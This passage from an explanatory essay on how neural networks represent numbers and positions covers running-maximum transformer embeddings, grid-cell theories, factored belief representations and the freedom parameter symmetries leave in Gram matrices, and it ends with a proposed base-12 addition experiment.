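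On a ray, though, the score of answer j is a(i)·(p·U(j)). Changing i multiplies every answer's score by the same positive amount, so the same answer scores highest for every i. The network therefore needs a second component unless its readout has a bias (a fixed amount added to each answer's score).

That component doesn't have to be curved. Put number i at (a(i), 1), on a straight line that misses the origin, and let U(j) be (2a(j), −a(j)²). The score is then

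2a(i)·a(j) − a(j)² = a(i)² − (a(i) − a(j))²,

which is highest when j = i. Comparison still works, because the constant coordinate adds the same amount to every attention score. The theory therefore forecasts growing lengths and some structure off the ray, but no sine waves.

### What the trained network looks like

The lengths increased as predicted for 99.3% of pairs. The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance and ordered the numbers almost perfectly. For a typical number, it also explained 99.8% of the variation in that number's inner products with the others. The remaining dimensions contained a curve, which the network used to identify the answer.

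The derivation also implies that inputs should be harder when the larger number comes first, because the smaller number then has to attend more to the larger one than to itself. When the larger number comes last, it only has to attend to itself. Hindupur and colleagues tested all 499,500 pairs in both orders, and the network got 99.97% right with the larger number last and 98.8% with it first. For neighbouring numbers with the larger one first, such as 501 and then 500, accuracy fell to 56%, and in nearly all the errors the network gave the smaller number.

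However, the assumption of all-or-nothing attention holds only approximately. Just 3% of those neighbouring pairs met the condition for attending mostly to the larger number. In many of the others, the readout still recovered the larger number from a blend of the two embeddings.

If order and identity are separate, patching should change one without the other. Take the sequence 1, 300, 250, 400, and copy parts of the embedding of 600 into the embedding of 300. The theory predicts these outputs:

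| Part copied from 600 | Output after 250 | Output after 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 400 |
| Order coordinate | 300 | 300 |
| Everything except the order coordinate | 600 | 400 |
| Whole vector | 600 | 600 |

In tests of this kind, copying everything except the order coordinate changed the reported number as predicted at 92% of positions. Copying only the order coordinate made the patched number remain the maximum for longer at only 40% of positions. When the competing number was close in size, the patched number usually got the highest score, but attention was too spread out for the network to output it. Neither patch had the other's effect at more than 3% of positions. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers replaced a smaller number's order coordinate with that of the true maximum, and the network output the smaller number in 87% of cases.

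A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction was about 78° away from the one the network uses to compare them.

### Changing the comparison and changing the readout

The theory also has implications for the two variants in the first section. With distance-based attention, the current number's score with itself is always the highest, because every embedding is at distance zero from itself, so the argument for growing lengths no longer applies. With a distance-based readout, the network chooses the answer whose output vector is closest to the rescaled result of attention, so a ray could in principle be enough for the whole task.

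| Network | Variance in first component | Shape of the embeddings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | Curve stretched along the order direction | 99.96% |
| Distance-based readout | 69.3% | Curve stretched along the order direction | 99.0% |
| Distance-based attention | 2.7% | No visible order | 96.3% |

The order direction disappeared when the theory no longer required it. This is evidence against the statistics account, at least in its pairwise form. The inputs are independent random draws, so no two numbers appear together more often than chance, and co-occurrence gives no reason to expect an order direction in any version. The result is weaker evidence against the learning account, because changing the attention also changes the gradients.

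It also isn't evidence that training favours efficient shapes. The researchers used no weight decay, and the vectors grow longer because this kind of attention needs them to, not for efficiency. A ray is provably the most efficient shape, but nothing in the training explicitly rewarded efficiency.

The task predicts the stretch and the need for a second component, but not that component's curved shape. The curve remained when the readout didn't need it, although that network trained on a tenth of the data for more epochs, so the two networks are not exactly comparable. For numbers below about 800, the similarities between the parts of their vectors off the order direction depend mostly on the distance between the numbers, with an R² of about 0.81. The lemma then implies approximate sine waves, but Hindupur and colleagues could not say where this shift symmetry comes from. One possibility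 is that the network learns similar vectors for 500 and 501 because they are interchangeable in most sequences. The curve may also depend on the comparison, since it was not visible with distance-based attention either.

### Grid cells

Neuroscientists have argued for longer about whether a shape can be predicted from the operation it serves. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex. Each one fires whenever the animal is at a point on a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice that is shifted to a different position for each cell, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. Animals appear to use these cells for path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their movements.

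Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, tried to derive this pattern. They required every movement Δ to have one matrix that updates the representation g from any position x:

g(x + Δ) = T(Δ)·g(x).

This is the two-dimensional version of "five months later", and it again leads to waves. Each neuron's activity must be a constant plus sines and cosines of position, and a population of N neurons must use fewer than N/2 frequencies.

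Hexagons require further assumptions. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, each has a limited amount of activity, and the representation should keep positions apart. For the last of these, the researchers minimised the sum of

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

over pairs of positions, giving more weight to pairs that are far apart and often visited. Once two representations are well over σ apart, separating them further gains little.

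The limits on firing favour lattices. A neuron that follows cos θ needs an added constant of 1 to keep its firing rate non-negative, and that constant uses up activity without encoding position. The combination cos θ + ½·cos 2θ never falls below −0.75, so it needs a constant of only 0.75. Adding waves at multiples of the original frequency therefore saves activity and produces a pattern that repeats as a lattice. The population has few frequencies to share, so the other neurons have to use the same ones, which makes them shifted copies of the same pattern.

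The frequencies must be high enough for the waves to vary within the area the animal visits, but low enough to separate distant positions rather than very close ones. A hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into that band. Waves within one lattice repeat together, so they cannot distinguish positions where the pattern repeats, which favours adding modules with unrelated spacings. Parts of this argument are heuristic, but simulations produced several modules of roughly hexagonal cells.

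The theory also predicted that modules should be rotated by 3° to 8° relative to one another, and a rough comparison with recordings published in 2012 supported this. In three dimensions, it predicts a regular lattice, but recordings from animals show irregular firing. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that animals navigate suboptimally in three dimensions. They may be right, but explaining failed predictions this way makes the theory hard to refute.

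The main objection is that networks trained on path integration rarely develop grids. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned to do so, but few had even one grid-like unit. Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when each output unit had a peak of activity at one place with a dip around it, and only for particular versions of that pattern. Coordinates and simple peaks did not produce them. The width of the peak set the spacing of the grid, and networks formed one module at most. When the output units were more varied, as they are in the brain, the networks still tracked position but had no grids.

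*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) defends the link with path integration while treating the dip and non-negative firing as essential conditions. Its explanation applies the lemma from the first section to the table of similarities between the required outputs at different positions. The dip gives the largest eigenvalues to waves of one intermediate frequency, and non-negative firing favours combining three of these waves into a hexagonal pattern. The same pattern appeared in a network that does no path integration.

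Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue in their reply, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), that this is a theory of the outputs researchers chose, not of path integration. They also examined new code from Sorscher's group that produced square lattices from simple peaks. When they reduced dropout, the random silencing of units during training, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position well. Their objection is persuasive for these networks, and it also applies to the packing account.

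But path integration does explain something that the outputs don't. In a review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that without it, such models produce hexagonal cells whose lattices fall into two orientations about 30° apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. The reviewers also compared the best codes for position when neurons are scarce:

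| Benefit of separating positions | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing with distance | Cells that fire in one place | One grid module |
| Levels off once positions are distinct | Cells that fire in several unrelated places | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, all four cases produce cells that each fire in one place. The operation therefore predicts the shifted copies only when combined with a particular objective and a shortage of neurons. The two sides also disagree less than they did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had proposed that path integration might be sufficient alongside non-negative activity, high capacity and resistance to errors. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Schaeffer's group later obtained several modules by training a network under similar conditions.

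Even where the predicted grids do appear, tracking position doesn't always depend on them. Some trained networks also contain cells that respond in parallel bands, and these networks can track position without their grid cells.

The same limits apply to numbers. Requiring one fixed matrix for "add three" leads to waves when the vectors stay bounded, but it doesn't determine the waves' periods.

### What a model has to remember

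Another kind of forecast starts from the information a model needs to predict the next token. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated tokens from five hidden processes running side by side. An ideal predictor can summarise its information about each process with three numbers, such as the probabilities of three hidden states, which vary in only two dimensions because one constraint links them. A model could track every combination of states together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes are independent, both allow equally good predictions.

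The researchers worked out both geometries exactly and then trained transformers to see which one appeared. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with 135 for the joint geometry. A larger transformer with 480 dimensions, which had room for either geometry, gave similar results.

This meets the requirement for a rival prediction better than most work on circles, but it doesn't show that the shape makes later operations require less computation. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions worse, transformers still began with a geometry that represented them separately and only gradually added dimensions. That looks more like a bias in learning than a search for the best final solution.

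The architecture also affects the shape. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate representations had shapes related to, but distinct from, those of an ideal predictor. They link the difference to constraints on how a transformer can update its estimates.

### How much the function leaves open

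Predicting a Gram matrix assumes that what a network computes restricts how it represents its inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak that restriction can be in networks with one hidden layer.

The Gram matrix of a hidden layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions. A neuron with activities v across all inputs contributes v·vᵀ, the table of products of those activities. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights quadruples this contribution without changing the network's output. Adding a neuron with zero output weights also leaves the output unchanged, whatever the neuron responds to. With enough of these added neurons, and large enough activities in them, the Gram matrix mostly reflects activity that has no effect on the output.

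A wider network's geometry can vary more without changing its function, up to limits that don't depend on the function. Suppose a ReLU network receives the twelve months as one-hot inputs. By Theiss and colleagues' formula, 65 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to make the similarities between months correlate almost perfectly with any chosen pattern or its opposite. A network whose output is unrelated to the calendar could therefore have almost the same pattern of similarities as a month circle.

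Adding a penalty can remove this freedom. If a network computes its function with the smallest possible total squared weight, neurons that contribute nothing disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, every such network has the same Gram matrix, whatever its width. So a forecast has to specify a penalty, and it matters whether training reduces it.

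Even then, the penalty only selects among implementations of one function, and a task may allow several functions. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons to compute XOR on single bits and found six solutions. These fell into two families, and the Gram matrices of one family were almost unrelated to those of the other.

The running-maximum network had less freedom because its attention compared embeddings directly. With ordinary learned matrices, the argument about lengths fails. Put number i at (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), with θᵢ rising from 0° to 90°, so that all the vectors have length one. Let one attention matrix turn the current number's vector (x, y) into (0, x + y), and let the other leave earlier vectors unchanged. The score is then

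(cos θ_q + sin θ_q)·sin θ_k,

which rises with k for every q, so the head still finds the maximum. If the output vectors are the same as the embeddings, the score of answer j is cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), which is highest when j = i. A quarter of a circle therefore serves both operations without growing lengths. Language models have learned attention matrices, so a forecast for them must include what those matrices can change and how much weight the change requires.

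### An illustration in base 12

In ordinary text, people's habits and decimal arithmetic both favour periods of 2, 5 and 10, so those periods can't distinguish between the accounts. The experiments in bases 10, 15 and 16 changed the notation of the sums but used no text. A fairer test could, for example, keep people's decimal habits in the text while making the network add in base 12.

Researchers would take ordinary text with numbers up to 1,727, remove worked sums and rewrite the numbers in base 12. A price of 50 becomes 42, because 50 is four twelves and two. The rewriting doesn't change how often each value appears, so multiples of five and ten are still unusually common. The tokenizer would store each block of three base-12 digits as one token. The same network would learn to add much longer numbers in this notation, which requires adding blocks on a cycle of 12³ = 1,728. The researchers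 would fix the architecture, optimiser and weight decay in advance, and examine only networks that learned to add accurately.

| Account | Expected periods | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2, 5 and 10 | Which numbers are common in the text |
| Computation | 3, 4 and 12 | The base of the sums |
| Learning | Periods that fit the cycle of 1,728 but differ between runs | The starting weights |
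| Packing | Slow waves across the whole range | The number of available dimensions |

The entry for the computation account assumes that networks split addition into coprime parts, here 3 and 4, which the earlier experiments leave in doubt. Without this assumption, the account predicts only that each wave's period should divide the cycle length of 1,728 evenly. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so a circle of period 5 gives the wrong position whenever a sum wraps round.

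The two accounts also predict different Gram matrices, which researchers could write down before training. On the statistics account, with equally strong circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, numbers 10 apart have a similarity of 3 and numbers 12 apart have 0.5. On the computation account, with equally strong circles of periods 3, 4 and 12, the values are −1 and 3. So 24 should be more similar to 34 than to 36 on the statistics account, and more similar to 36 on the computation account. Researchers should also use probes to test for remainders on unseen numbers, rather than rely on Fourier spikes.

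Training separate networks on text alone, sums alone and both would show where each period comes from. Researchers could test the computation account against the learning account by strengthening an arbitrary wave in the starting embeddings, such as one that makes 137 turns over the cycle. The learning account predicts that this wave will often remain dominant, while the computation account, with the coprime assumption, predicts a return to 3, 4 and 12.

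A network trained on both text and sums might contain both sets of periods. Patching could then test what each set does. If the computation account is right, moving a number on the circles of periods 3, 4 and 12 should change the network's sums, while moving it on the circle of period 5 should mainly change which words and numbers the network predicts next in ordinary text.
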